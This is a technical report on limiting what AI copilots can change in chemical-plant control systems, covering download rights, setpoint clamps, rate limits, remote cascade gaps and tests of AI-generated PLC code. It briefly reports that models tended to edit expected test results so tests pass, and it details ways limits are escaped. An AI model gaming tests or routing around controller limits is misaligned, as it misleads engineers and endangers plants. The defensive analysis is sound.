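In Alhazmi's design, the software queries the language model every two hours and whenever a new alarm occurs. If the model could raise alarm limits, it could delay when a problem is checked, both by people and by the model itself.

A plant might still consider letting a copilot tighten limits but not loosen them. Alhazmi's model could switch on protective control functions that engineers had built in advance, but could not switch them off again during the episode. This one-way permission is safer than permission in both directions, but it can still cause harm. In one episode, a different model switched on such functions and cut production when the plant needed no help, and the changes drained a vessel until the plant tripped. Tightening an alarm can also cause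 harm. If a copilot lowered the reactor's high alarm to 151 °C, the alarm would sound during normal operation, and operators would soon stop paying attention to it.

### The same number as a parameter or a constant

Engineers could store the reactor's upper setpoint limit of 155 °C as a parameter, which an account with the right permission can change while the plant runs. Changing it would then be a third-tier write. If they instead wrote 155 into the control logic as a constant, changing it would require a download, which is a fourth-tier write. Operators would notice no difference, because the controller would reject setpoints above 155 °C in both cases.

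Real systems mix the two forms. In Fermilab's cryogenic plant, the alarm logic is in the controller, but staff set the alarm limits from the operator screens. At Covestro, software could write limits, priorities and enable settings to the running controllers, but the 103 conditional alarms needed a download. Whether a copilot can change a setting also depends on the route it uses. In GE's CIMPLICITY, a software package for operator screens, the highest value that users may set for a point is a read-only attribute, according to GE's *SETPOINT_HIGH and SETPOINT_HIGH_N*. A copilot that used only that attribute could read the limit but not change it.

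Engineers have good reason to prefer parameters, because they can change one in minutes if the plant starts making a new product that needs 157 °C. Changing a constant requires a download, which has to wait for a suitable time, and in some areas of the Covestro site that opportunity comes less than once every five years. A constant protects the limit better than a parameter does, but only if the copilot cannot download.

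A plant can also combine the two forms by putting a constant ceiling on the parameter:

limit in force = the lower of the parameter and 158 °C

setpoint in force = the lower of the requested setpoint and the limit in force

When the limit parameter is 155 °C, a copilot that can write only setpoints cannot set a temperature above 155 °C. An engineer with configuration rights can raise the limit to 158 °C without a download, but any higher limit requires one. The 158 °C ceiling leaves room below the top of the reactor's envelope for its ordinary variation of 2 °C.

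A limit's tier therefore depends on how it is stored and who can change it there, not on its name or purpose. Plant staff have to check this for each limit, and again whenever the control logic changes. If an engineer later changes a limit from a constant into a parameter to avoid a download, a copilot with configuration rights may gain authority over it, although nobody has changed the copilot's permissions.

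## Downloads of control logic

A ceiling of 158 °C written into the control logic limits an account only if that account cannot download logic, because an account that can download could load a program that raises the ceiling to 185 °C or removes it.

### From an edit to a running program

The edit to the example plant's coolant pump rule delays closing the feed valve by 60 seconds. At first, it exists only in the engineering database. The engineering software then compiles the project, translating it into instructions the controller can execute. Compiling exposes errors of form, such as a misspelt variable name, but not a bad delay, because 60 and 0 are both valid numbers.

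The download transfers the compiled program to the controller. Once started, the program runs in short cycles called scans. In each scan, the controller reads its inputs, executes the logic and updates its outputs.

Vendors divide these steps differently. According to Rockwell Automation's *Deploy a project to a controller*, someone must first turn the key switch on the controller to REM (remote), because FactoryTalk Design Studio cannot deploy a project when the switch is at RUN or PROG. After the transfer, the controller stays in Program mode until a user goes online with it and sets it to Run. PLCnext's *Transferring a project to the controller* describes one button that compiles, transfers and starts the project. The user needs an authorised role by default, but a site can switch user authentication off. A copilot that could press that button could start new control logic in the plant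 with a single action.

### Online changes, partial downloads and full downloads

An online change sends only the modified parts of a program to the controller and does not stop the program, according to *Performing an Online Change* by CODESYS, whose programming software many controller makers use. A partial download replaces one module, such as a single control loop, and leaves the others running. A full download replaces the whole program.

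| Kind of load | Outputs | Stored values |
|---|---|---|
| Online change | The program keeps updating them, though new code can move them in its first cycle | Existing variables keep their values, and new ones take their initial values |
| Partial download | Those of the replaced module may pause or jump; the rest carry on | The module's settings can return to the values in the engineering database |
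| Full download | Usually the program stops, and each output holds its last value or goes to a preset one | Most variables return to their initial values |

During a full download, the example reactor's coolant valve might stay at 40%, with nothing correcting the temperature until the new program starts. The restart can also undo earlier changes. Beckhoff's *Command Download* states that a download reinitialises all variables except persistent ones, which engineers have marked to retain their values. Suppose that after a near miss, engineers lowered the reactor's upper setpoint limit from 155 to 152 °C in the running controller, but left 155 as the initial value in the program. Unless the limit is a persistent variable, the next full download resets it to 155 °C, even if the new logic doesn't involve setpoints.

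An online change can cause the opposite mismatch. If a copilot edits the initial value from 155 to 152 °C and someone loads the edit online, the existing variable keeps the value 155, although the program text now shows 152. Schneider Electric's *Online Change* warns that code loaded this way can behave differently than after a complete initialisation, and that this could cause death or serious injury. Beckhoff's *Performing an Online Change* describes a related fault with pointers, variables that hold the memory address of another variable. If the change resizes that other variable, the pointer no longer delivers the right value.

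Some controllers load a change in pieces. On certain Panasonic models, a change that affects both the main program and the program that runs on a timed interrupt takes two steps, and Panasonic's *Download program code changes to PLC* warns that the controller may be in an inconsistent state between the steps. If the new main program passed temperatures in tenths of a degree and the old interrupt program still used whole degrees, the interrupt program would read 150 °C as 1,500 °C.

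A small edit can also rule out an online change. In ABB's version of the CODESYS software, a symbol in the status bar turns red when an edit requires a full download. Engineers should check the symbol before they load a copilot's work, because even a request for a minor correction may have led to an edit that stops the program when loaded.

### Why new logic escapes the old limits

A clamp works only while the controller runs the code that contains it. When a copilot writes a setpoint of 170 °C, the controller receives the number as data, and the clamp's code reduces it. A download replaces the code itself. Once the controller runs the new program, only the clamps in that program apply, and the old code can't be used to check the new code. The new program could even keep the setpoint clamp unchanged and add a line elsewhere that closes the coolant valve.

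A download can replace any limit written in the control code, so such limits cannot bound it. This is the main reason for putting control logic in the highest tier. A download also includes the powers of the lower tiers, because the new program can set its own setpoints, gains and alarm limits. Key switches and permissions can prevent a download, but they do not restrict what the new program does once it is loaded.

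Limits outside the replaced program remain in force after a download. Suppose the coolant valve's positioner, the device that moves the valve to the position the controller commands, has a minimum opening of 20%, and a faulty new program commands 0%. The reactor was steady at 150 °C with the valve 40% open, and each percentage point of opening changes the temperature by about 1 °C, so the temperature settles near 170 °C. Without the minimum, it would rise toward 190 °C and trip the reactor on the way. The minimum prevents the trip, but the temperature still leaves the operating envelope. A valve that cannot close below 20% may also overcool the reactor at low feed. If engineers can change the positioner's minimum over the control network, a copilot with configuration rights may be able to change it too. A mechanical stop on the valve avoids that problem.

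A limit in a separate controller helps only if it lies between the new code and the plant. If another controller caps the setpoint before sending it to the temperature controller, new code in the temperature controller can ignore the capped value. A separate coolant flow controller that rejects targets below a minimum flow would still work, provided the copilot cannot also download to it.

Downloads of control logic affect the safety system least, because it has its own hardware and program. By default, Honeywell's Experion control system has no access to the safety controller, its databases or its application, according to Honeywell's Johan School in Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026). In the example plant, the 180 °C trip would therefore still work after any download to the DCS. But the coolant pump rule is in the DCS, so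 a download can remove it. If the pump then fails, nothing shuts the feed automatically until the reactor reaches 180 °C, and opening the coolant valve does little without the pump. A plant that depends on such a rule for safety should put it in the safety system. The trip doesn't prevent harm at lower temperatures, such as a spoiled batch.

### What engineering copilots can load

Most engineering copilots work on the project in the engineering software and leave the download to people. Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot* lists the requests users can make. The copilot can create programs and routines, rename variables, allocate a program to a controller and schedule it to run. It can explain safety-related code but cannot modify it. The list has no command for deployment, which remains a separate procedure that involves the key switch and the change to Run. However,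 the copilot's allocations determine which programs the next deployment will send to which controller.

Honeywell presented its engineering tools in June 2026. In an example from Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), an engineer asks for the controls of a fourth boiler, modelled on the third, and the software generates control strategies, operator displays and test scripts. Further tools that turn written descriptions and plant diagrams into control strategies are due in early 2027. The announcements describe designing control logic, not loading it into controllers. Shale Magazine, a trade outlet, reports that a human must review and approve the drafts the software produces. This is the intended procedure, and a plant would still need to establish which actions the software itself prevents.

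CODESYS gives a model more direct access to the project. Its server, released in April 2026 and described in the company's *AI Meets IEC 61131-3*, lets models such as Claude and GPT read a project, write code into it, compile it and correct the errors. Changes to the project take effect immediately, and the software can undo them only to a limited extent, so the company recommends version control. It also plans to add tools for monitoring and debugging a live controller. A plant that has already approved this copilot should review it again when those tools arrive, because an update could give the copilot access to the running process as well as the project.

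According to Siemens, its Eigen Engineering Agent also writes control software and configures the project. In a workflow published by Siemens (2026), the user reviews the code and imports it into the project. However, *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) lists an earlier Siemens copilot among the systems that can deploy. Plants should therefore check which version they have bought. WAGO's copilot answers in a chat window. WAGO (2026) advises customers to test everything the copilot generates before using it in production, and prohibits using the copilot where a failure could endanger life.

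Kersting and Benndorf, of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, built a research copilot that loads code. It has four levels of access: advice, code, compilation and deployment. The engineer has to trigger compilation and confirm each deployment. In a demonstration on a machine that sorts coloured discs, the engineer also chose to erase the controller's stored values before starting the new program. Erasing them does little harm on a sorting machine, but in the example reactor it could reset the setpoint limits.

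### Keeping edit rights apart from download rights

DeltaV has separate locks for editing the engineering database and downloading from it, so a copilot can be allowed to edit but not download. Dusing, for example, reserved downloads for holders of the System Admin key.

A copilot's edit can still reach the controller through someone else's download. Suppose the copilot saves its 60-second delay on Monday, and on Thursday an engineer corrects a display unit in the same module and downloads it. The controller receives both changes, though the engineer meant to load only one. To prevent this, the copilot should work on a separate copy of the project, and its edits should enter the main database only after review.

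The approval also has to apply to the exact version that goes into the controller. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-writing system that cancels all earlier test results after any change to the code. Before delivery, the system compares the file's digital fingerprint with that of the last version that compiled successfully. A plant could make a similar comparison before download and reject any program whose fingerprint differs from that of the approved version.

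### How often the generated code works

In recent benchmarks, far more code compiles than controls equipment correctly. Most of these benchmarks use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which run machines and smaller plants, and Structured Text, a standard programming language for industrial controllers.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight models 301 short tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every cycle. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, connected generated programs to simulated machines and checked whether the machines finished the job safely. Tu and colleagues tested separate functions with a formal verifier, and also tested logic that had to fit into existing plant projects. All three tested GPT-5.5:

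| Test | Tasks | Compiled or passed a first check | Behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 301 | 97% | 84% matched the reference in every cycle |
| Tu and colleagues, functions | 117 | 99% (average of seven models) | 82% met at least four-fifths of their stated properties |
| Tu and colleagues, plant projects | 65 | 100% | Score of 65 out of 100 for matching outputs |
| Kim and colleagues, easy and medium | 70 | 98% (all levels) | 84% of test cases |
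| Kim and colleagues, hard | 30 | 98% (all levels) | 25% of test cases |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Tu and colleagues let the model use tools and repair its code, while the other figures come from a single attempt. Newer models would probably score higher. They have already overtaken first-generation systems such as Agents4PLC (2024), which, according to Kersting and Benndorf, produced verifiable code for 68% of easy tasks and 42% of medium ones with GPT-4o.

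Models fail more often on harder tasks. Across the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested, the success rate fell from 87% on tasks with reference programs of up to 20 lines to 49% on those with more than 80. In the hard tasks that Kim and colleagues set, independent jobs share equipment. GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety constraint in 65% of runs on the hard motion-control tasks. These tasks are for machines, and a chemical plant has different hazards, but DCS logic also has to coordinate shared equipment.

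The errors are mostly ones that a compiler has no way to detect. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs:

| Main error | Share |
|---|---|
| Updating outputs wrongly | 27% |
| Arithmetic or boundary values | 22% |
| Timing or order of calls | 16% |
| Reset or priority between commands | 10% |
| Keeping or overwriting stored values | 9% |
| Other | 16% |

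Many such errors appear in some cycles but are gone by the last one. One program was meant to move values along a row of four positions, but it assigned them in the wrong order, so a new value filled all four at once, and a later reset hid the mistake. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs, and checking every fifth cycle would have missed 34. In a plant, a valve that wrongly opens for one cycle may do no harm, but a wrong pulse can start a pump or reset a trip.

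CODESYS reports that, in its own pilots, models repeatedly duplicated logic that should have been in one place, gave library functions the wrong settings and hard-coded constants. If a copilot writes a 155 °C limit directly into three programs, an engineer who later lowers the limit may miss one.

The closest test for DCS logic comes from ABB. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to turn written plant descriptions into function block diagrams, a graphical form of control logic. Across 65 sections from ten invented but realistic plants, the model made 98.6% of the required control connections correctly and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. The comparison left out the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic that join the main blocks, because they can be written in many valid ways. Interlocks like the example plant's coolant pump rule consist largely of such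 logic, so the 98.6% is weak evidence about them.

The reported saving of 94 to 96% in engineering time also excludes checking that the logic is correct, which takes an estimated 43 minutes per section whether a person or a model wrote it. Including that time in both cases reduces the saving to roughly 63 to 72%. This is still substantial, but most of the remaining work is review, which a hurried engineer can skip.

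### Checks that can stand in for a clamp

A clamp in the old logic cannot limit a download, so the plant has to examine the new program before running it. The 60-second delay in the coolant pump rule shows how the available checks differ.

At download, the CODESYS software compares the new program with the running version and lists the changed interfaces, the affected variables and every program unit with new code. This list makes it easy to spot edits that nobody requested, such as a new delay in the pump rule when the request was to rename a variable. It cannot show that a requested delay was a bad idea. Large changes are harder to review, and CODESYS warns that AI-generated changes are regularly too complex for human review alone.

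Simulation runs the new program against a model of the plant and can catch faults in how the program and the equipment work together. In one case from Kim and colleagues, a program closed a gripper, waited a fixed time and raised the lift, leaving the workpiece behind whenever the gripper was slow. The commands were in the right order, so checking only their order would have missed the fault. A simulation covers only the events that someone includes. If the coolant pump never stops in the simulated run, the delay never appears. Even if the pump does stop, a model in which the reactor warms by 3 °C a minute would show only 3 °C of extra heating, and the test might pass even though the real reactor could warm faster at high feed.

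The copilot should not be able to edit the tests. CODESYS has found that models tend to change the expected results to make a test pass instead of correcting the fault.

Formal verification checks mathematically whether a stated property holds for every input the program could receive, within a model of how the program runs. For the example plant, one property could be that the feed valve's command is "closed" whenever the coolant pump is stopped. The new rule breaks that property for 60 seconds, and a verifier could find this even if nobody thought to simulate a pump failure. Another property could be that the setpoint in force never exceeds 158 °C. If the plant's software blocks every download that fails this check, the check limits new programs as the clamp limits setpoints.

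This works only for properties that someone has stated correctly. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which a model wrote both the program and the properties. Both required confirmation that a receiving device had the workpiece before the gripper released it, but the device could not receive it until the gripper let go. The program satisfied the properties but never finished the job. People who know the process should therefore write the properties, and the copilot should have no authority to change them.

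Verifiers also have trouble with some kinds of code. When Tu and colleagues examined 32 programs with timers, their verifier reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties. The 60-second delay needs a timer, so the same could happen with the new pump rule. A plant should treat a missing verdict as a failed check and send the program to an engineer.

Combining checks helps, though researchers disagree about how much. When Tu and colleagues added requirements review, compilation and live testing, the score of one of the smaller models they tested rose from 23 to 54 on plant projects. But when Chen and colleagues rebuilt the system with GPT-4o, 46% of its programs passed, compared with 73% when the same model wrote code directly. Kim and colleagues found no consistent improvement from four systems of this kind. Both groups had to adapt the systems and limit their budgets, which may have worsened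 the results.

In staged loading, engineers can load new logic into a spare controller with no plant attached, then into a less critical unit, and finally into the reactor's controller. This reveals programs that fail to start, lose their stored values or misbehave in ordinary operation. But weeks of ordinary operation would not reveal the delay in the pump rule. To find it, staff would have to stop the coolant pump while the reactor is empty and watch the feed valve.

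Once someone notices a fault, returning to the previous version limits how long it lasts. This requires another download, with the same risk of stopped outputs and reset values, so engineers should save the running values along with the old program. The controller can also return to an older version by accident. *Codesys Download/Online Edit Boot Application*, a post on a forum for Opto 22 controller users, warns that after a power loss the controller goes back to the last fully downloaded version, unless engineers have set online changes to also update the stored copy. If they had corrected the pump rule by online change without that setting, a power cut months later could bring back the 60-second delay.

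## How limits inside the controller bound a write

Unless someone downloads a new program to the controller, every setpoint request must pass through the same few steps before it moves the coolant valve. Each step can stop or reduce the request, but several do so only if engineers have configured them.

### From the request to the valve

The controller first selects which setpoint to use. Rockwell Automation's PPID block holds separate setpoints from the operator, the control program, an external system, an override and another controller's cascade signal, but it uses only one at a time. Rockwell Automation's *PPID setpoint source and clamping limits* describes a screen that shows them side by side. If the operator is in charge of the example reactor and a copilot writes 155 °C as the external setpoint, that number changes on the screen but the reactor stays at 150 °C. The external source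 is off by default. Even after engineers switch it on, an external system cannot take over from an operator who has locked the loop unless the engineers change another setting.

In blocks that follow the Foundation Fieldbus standard, engineers list the permitted modes, and a copilot's remote setpoint has no effect if remote cascade is not on the list. The block may also be in a different mode from the one requested. For example, a bad measurement forces a control block into manual mode, according to *ControlCare Application Designer*, a manual from the Swiss instrument maker Endress+Hauser. A copilot therefore has to read the actual mode to know whether its setpoint will take effect.

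The controller then clamps the request. Here min takes the lower of two values and max the higher:

limited request = min( max( request, low limit ), high limit )

Next, the rate limit controls how fast the setpoint approaches that value. For a rising setpoint:

new setpoint = min( limited request, old setpoint + rate limit × cycle time )

For a falling setpoint, the controller subtracts the permitted change and takes the higher value. The PID formula uses the new setpoint to calculate the error and the output, and the controller clamps the output as well:

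valve signal = min( max( PID output, lowest output ), highest output )

Suppose the reactor's setpoint limits are 140 and 160 °C, the edges of its operating envelope, and the rate limit is 0.5 °C a minute. (A real plant should choose narrower limits, such as the 145 to 155 °C used earlier.) The reactor is steady at 150 °C when the copilot asks for 175 °C. The controller clamps the request to 160 °C, and the setpoint rises to 155 °C after 10 minutes and 160 °C after 20. With the present tuning, the reactor temperature lags the rising setpoint by about 2.5 °C. Without the rate limit, the setpoint would jump by 10 °C, and the proportional term would immediately reduce the coolant valve opening from 40% to 20%.

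The rate limit gives the operator 20 minutes to notice and object. It also holds against repeated small writes, which can defeat a limit on the size of each change, because the setpoint moves no faster with ten writes a minute than with one.

The two limits can also act in the other order. Rockwell Automation's block clamps first and then ramps, while another maker's manual, *SV variation rate & high/low limiter*, lists the rate limiter first. The order makes no difference to the copilot's request for 175 °C, but it could matter if an engineer lowers the high limit to 152 °C while the setpoint is at 158 °C. A controller that clamps first would bring the setpoint down over 12 minutes, and one that clamps last would drop it immediately.

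### Units and default values of the rate limit

Engineers can easily enter a rate limit that does almost nothing. According to Beall, DeltaV takes the rate in measurement units per second, so a limit of 0.5 °C a minute is entered as 0.0083. An engineer who enters 0.5 allows 30 °C a minute, and the setpoint reaches 160 °C in 20 seconds. The manual for one Yokogawa field instrument instead defines the limit as the change allowed per execution period, so the right number depends on how often the block runs.

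In several of these systems, setting the rate limit to zero turns it off rather than freezing the setpoint. Zero is the default in Rockwell Automation's block, and the default in a Yokogawa valve positioner is infinity, which has the same effect. If a plant has never configured a rate limit, there is probably none in effect.

### When the copilot stops sending values

A block leaves remote cascade mode if the other computer marks a value as bad, or if

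time since the last value > shed time

Endress+Hauser lists four fallbacks:

| Fallback | Effect on the example reactor |
|---|---|
| Normal | The block takes the next permitted mode that needs no outside computer: cascade, then automatic, then manual |
| Automatic | The PID calculation continues with the operator in charge of the setpoint |
| Manual | The valve stays where it is, and nothing corrects the temperature |
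| Retained | The block returns to the mode it remembers from before |

Each fallback comes in two versions, one that returns to remote cascade automatically when the computer starts sending again and one that does not. Automatic mode without the return suits the reactor best, because the loop keeps working and a copilot that has crashed and restarted does not regain control of the reactor until an operator has looked at it.

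Honeywell's *Advanced Process Manager Control Functions and Algorithms* (2003), the manual for an older Honeywell controller, describes a different fallback, which leaves a request flag on so the supervisory computer can resume control later without the operator. Setting the shed time to zero disables this fallback.

Language models can be slow enough to trigger the timeout by accident. With a shed time of 30 seconds, the model in Vyas and Mercangöz's heater experiment would often have lost remote control between answers. *PID Function Block*, a manual for such blocks, recommends increasing the shed time if it is too low, but the block then takes longer to detect a real failure.

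A plant could instead have a small program resend the copilot's last setpoint every second. The timeout would then monitor only that program, and the model could hang for an hour while the block kept receiving 158 °C. To prevent this, the program should stop resending once the model's last answer is more than, say, five minutes old. The timeout also detects only missing or bad-status values, so it would not catch a copilot that sends 175 °C every second.

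Staff also need to know which setpoint the controller uses after a fallback. Yokogawa says that a block falling back from cascade to automatic continues with the user-set setpoint. If the copilot had been holding the reactor at 158 °C and the operator had last entered 150 °C three weeks earlier, returning to the operator's entry would lower the target by 8 °C. Staff can easily test in advance whether a particular system keeps the last remote value or restores the operator's.

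### What an interlock does to the setpoint

In Rockwell Automation's block, an interlock trip overrides the output with a preset value by default and leaves the setpoint unchanged. Engineers can choose to hold the last good setpoint, switch to a preset one, or make the setpoint equal to the current measurement.

Suppose an interlock opens the coolant valve fully and the reactor cools to 130 °C. By default, the setpoint is still 150 °C when the interlock clears, so the controller immediately starts to close the valve and warm a reactor that may contain unreacted feed. A copilot could also have raised the setpoint during the trip, and the controller would then control to the new value. If the setpoint instead follows the measurement down to 130 °C, the loop restarts with no error, and the operator can decide when to raise the setpoint.

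The preset interlock setpoint also needs to be chosen carefully, because Rockwell Automation's block accepts any value within the measurement range, which is 100 to 200 °C for the example reactor.

By default, the block does not apply the output limits to the interlock's valve position. This is sensible, because a limit that keeps the coolant valve below 80% in normal operation should not stop it from opening fully in an emergency.

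Honeywell's older controller has a stronger limit, a shutdown flag that a program can set. When the flag is set, the loop switches to manual and the output goes to a preset safe value. Nobody can change the mode or the output until logic or a program clears the flag, and someone then has to restart the loop by hand. A copilot's writes to the valve during the shutdown would have no effect, provided the copilot could not clear the flag.

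The same controller lets plant logic force a loop into a particular mode and hold it there. A plant could use this to block a copilot's setpoints during start-up. However, an operator or a program can disable this hold at any time, so the copilot's account would need to be denied that permission.

### The missing clamp in remote cascade mode

In Foundation Fieldbus blocks, the setpoint limits do not normally apply to setpoints from another computer. According to a Yokogawa manual, the block does not restrict the setpoint to its limits "except when entered by a human interface device". According to Endress+Hauser, the limits apply in automatic mode, but they apply in cascade and remote cascade only if engineers select the option "Obey SP limits if Cas or RCas". The rate limit of a control block applies only in automatic mode, even if they select this option.

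This arrangement probably made sense for cascade control, its original purpose. In a cascade, the setpoint comes from another controller with its own output limits, and a rate limit on the inner loop would delay the outer loop's corrections. But the arrangement leaves the mode designed for outside software with the fewest limits by default.

The example reactor shows how much this matters. Suppose the temperature overshoots a sudden change of target by 20% of the step. The copilot again asks for 175 °C:

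| Mode and option | Setpoint in force | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Rises to 160 °C over 20 minutes | Close to 160 °C |
| Remote cascade, option on | 160 °C at once | 162 °C |
| Remote cascade, option off | 175 °C at once | 180 °C, where the reactor trips |

In the last case, the 25 °C step makes the proportional term close the coolant valve completely, and the 5 °C overshoot takes the reactor to its trip temperature. The copilot has not changed a limit or exceeded its permissions. The operator's screen still shows an upper setpoint limit of 160 °C, so anyone checking the limits would find nothing wrong.

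The output clamp may still help, since Endress+Hauser applies it to PID blocks in every mode unless engineers disable it for manual mode. Like the valve positioner's 20% minimum, a 20% minimum output would prevent the trip but would not keep the reactor inside its envelope.

A DeltaV user encountered the missing rate limit with ordinary automation. In *How do you ramp when in RCAS?*, Colin described sequences that put controllers in remote cascade mode to keep operators from interfering. The engineers had configured setpoint ramps, but the setpoints jumped to their new values. Dicaire replied that the DeltaV documentation shows the setpoint bypassing the ramp in cascade mode, and advised generally ramping the remote setpoint at its source.

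This is good advice for a sequence that runs in the controller. For a copilot, though, the source is the AI product, which is the wrong place for a limit that has to hold when the product fails. Engineers can instead put a small module in the controller between the copilot and the PID block. The copilot writes its request to the module, which clamps and ramps the value before passing it on. The copilot may write only to the module, not to the PID block's own setpoint or mode.

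InstrumentationTools describes a similar limit function between two controllers in a furnace, where it protects the brick lining from air that is too hot. The limit can be a fixed setting that only qualified maintenance staff can change, or a value that operators adjust from a panel. For a copilot's module, the fixed setting is safer, because the copilot may be able to write to anything on an operator's panel.

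A plant could also leave the loop in automatic and let the copilot write the ordinary setpoint, so that both the clamp and the rate limit apply. But automatic mode has no timeout, so if the copilot writes 158 °C and then fails, the reactor stays at 158 °C until someone changes it. Engineers can avoid this by giving the module its own timeout.

### How four systems treat each source

The rules differ between products, even for functions with similar names:

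| System | Limits on an operator's setpoint | Limits on another computer's setpoint | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaV (Beall) | Apply | Apply only if engineers select the option | Automatic mode only |
| Field instruments (Yokogawa) | Apply in automatic | Apply only if engineers select the option | Automatic mode only |
| Advanced Process Manager (Honeywell) | Apply | Apply | An optional ramp, which a direct write to the setpoint cancels |
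| PPID block (Rockwell Automation) | Apply | Apply to whichever source is in charge | Applies to whichever source is in charge, but off by default |

The Yokogawa row covers instruments that run control loops themselves, not the company's CENTUM system, and the Honeywell controller is older than Experion. Plants with CENTUM or Experion need to check the manuals for their own versions. The restriction to automatic mode is not universal, since *SV variation rate & high/low limiter* describes a rate limit that also works in cascade and in a mode where a computer supplies the setpoint.

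DeltaV's setpoint filter, which Beall lists as working in all three modes, is a partial remedy. It smooths a jump but does not change the final setpoint. With a filter time of 10 minutes, a request for 175 °C would still bring the setpoint to about 166 °C after 10 minutes.

The output limits in Honeywell's controller, which looks safest in the table, do not apply when engineers configure the remote connection to write the output instead of the setpoint. A copilot connected that way could fully close the coolant valve, whatever the limits. The controller's tolerance check, which beeps and prompts for confirmation when a new value is far from the old one, covers only values that people enter by hand.

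Manual mode can also weaken the output limits. Rockwell Automation has an option to skip them in manual mode, and it is on by default. Yokogawa offers the same exemption as an option and explains it with the words "Trust the operator to do the right thing." Letting a copilot write the output in manual mode extends that trust to the copilot.

### Limits inside the AI product

AI products often come with their own limits. *Safety Guardrails*, by RLCore, which sells reinforcement-learning software for plants, lists permitted ranges for setpoints, a limit on the change per step and a manual on-off button. Unlike a simple clamp, the software could also count how often it has moved a setpoint that day, reject a combination of individually acceptable setpoints, or show the operator why a request was rejected.

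Limits in the copilot's software cover only writes that pass through the code that checks them. Suppose they keep the reactor temperature between 145 and 155 °C. A fault after the check could still turn 155 into 175, an update could restore the default range, or an engineer could add a second tool that writes to the controller directly. A clamp in the controller works in all these cases because it applies to whatever value arrives.

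Google's data centres had limits in both the AI product and the controller, and a process plant can too. The product's limits can be narrower and more elaborate because they aren't the last defence. When engineers calculate how hot the copilot could make the reactor, they should count only the controller's limits.

### Clamping a request or refusing it

When a copilot writes a setpoint of 175 °C to a controller with an upper limit of 160 °C, the controller can either set 160 °C or keep the current setpoint of 150 °C. Both responses keep the setpoint within its limits, but they leave the reactor at different temperatures.

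Refusing a request is better than clamping it when the request is probably a mistake, because clamping turns an absurd request into the most extreme setting the plant allows. With a cap of 200 parts per million at Oldsmar, a controller that refused the request for 11,100 would have left the setpoint at about 100, while one that clamped it would have doubled the dose.

Clamping is better than refusal when the request is in the right direction. If the reactor is at 158 °C and the copilot sends a setpoint of 138 °C to cool it quickly, a refusal leaves the target at 158 °C, while a clamp lowers it to the 140 °C limit. Clamping also suits a continuous stream of setpoints, where repeated refusals could look like a lost connection.

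Honeywell's controller follows this pattern for ratio and bias, two settings that adjust the setpoint. It refuses an operator's entry outside the limits but changes a program's out-of-range entry to the nearest limit. A copilot is a program, but its occasional writes resemble an operator's, so a plant should usually refuse its out-of-range requests. The controller should still clamp values to the limits in case a bad one gets past that check.

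The copilot also needs to receive the result of its write, which OPC UA reports in a status code. The OPC Foundation's *7.38.2 Common StatusCodes* includes one code for values out of range and another, Good_Clamped, for a value that the server accepted but clamped. The older OPC interface has an equivalent, according to Advosol's *OPCDA.NET Reference Manual*.

| Reply to the request for 175 °C | Setpoint target | What the copilot should conclude |
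|---|---|---|
| Bad_OutOfRange | 150 °C | The controller refused the write |
| Good_Clamped | 160 °C | The controller accepted only part of the change |
| Good | 160 °C, if the block clamps the value without informing the server | Nothing certain until it reads the setpoint back |
| Good_CompletesAsynchronously | Unknown | Nothing certain until it reads the setpoint back |

The OPC Foundation's *5.11.4.4 StatusCodes* says the server sends the last code when it has passed the value to an intermediate system but has no confirmation that the value reached its destination. The OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode* requires client software to check the status code before using any result. But Good_Clamped counts as a success, so a tool that checks only for success or failure would report to the copilot that the setpoint is 175 °C.

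Software for human operators can also lose this information. In *How to Detect OPC UA Foundation success codes*, JackLin described operator screens that clamped entries to a range based on the user's role. He wanted to show a message explaining why the value had changed, but could not find a way to detect the success code. Another forum member doubted that the screen software made the code available by default.

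A copilot with the wrong setpoint in its records can misinterpret accurate data. If the reactor is steady at 160 °C, 15 °C below the recorded target, the copilot may report a faulty valve, propose a higher gain or request 190 °C. Conventional controllers have a similar problem, called windup. In the furnace example from InstrumentationTools, the outer controller keeps raising its output after the limit has taken effect, and the metal later overshoots its target. Similarly, if a copilot's request stands at 190 °C and an engineer raises the limit from 160 to 165 °C for a new product, the setpoint starts rising at once, even though nobody has made a new request for a higher temperature.

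To avoid this, the copilot's software should read back the setpoint in force. In remote cascade mode, Foundation Fieldbus blocks return it as RCAS_OUT, which Fisher defines as the setpoint after ramping, filtering and limiting. With a rate limit, one reading isn't enough, because a reading of 153 °C six minutes after the request doesn't show whether the setpoint will stop at 155, 160 or 175 °C. Rockwell Automation's block also provides the value after clamping but before ramping, and a signal that the high limit is active. The copilot's software can then report that it requested 175 °C, the controller allows 160 °C and the setpoint is now 153 °C.

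### Conditions for an independent limit

A controller limit is independent of the copilot only if the copilot cannot change or avoid it. This requires a separate account for the copilot that has no permission to alter the limits.

The ban has to cover the rate limit, the shed time, the list of permitted modes and the option to obey limits in remote cascade, as well as the high and low values, because all of these affect how far a write can go. According to *PID Function Block*, engineers can change the control options only while the block is in manual or out of service. Taking away the copilot's right to change modes therefore gives the remote cascade option some protection, though someone else may still put the block in manual.

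The bypass setting deserves the same protection. According to *PID Control Block Parameter List*, a bypassed block sends the setpoint, as a percentage of its range, directly to the output. On the example reactor's range of 100 to 200 °C, a setpoint of 160 °C would open the coolant valve to 60% regardless of the temperature, even though the setpoint is within its limits.

The third condition is a test of every mode that the loop can enter, because the same limit may work in one mode and not in another. Staff don't have to request 175 °C from a running reactor to find out. An engineer can temporarily lower the high limit to 151 °C while the reactor is steady at 150 °C, and then use the copilot's account to make small writes:

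| Test | Result if the limits work |
|---|---|
| Write 152 °C in automatic | The setpoint stays at 150 °C or stops at 151 °C |
| Write 152 °C in remote cascade | The same |
| Write 151 °C in each mode | The setpoint takes 2 minutes to get there |
| Stop sending values in remote cascade | The block changes to automatic within the shed time |
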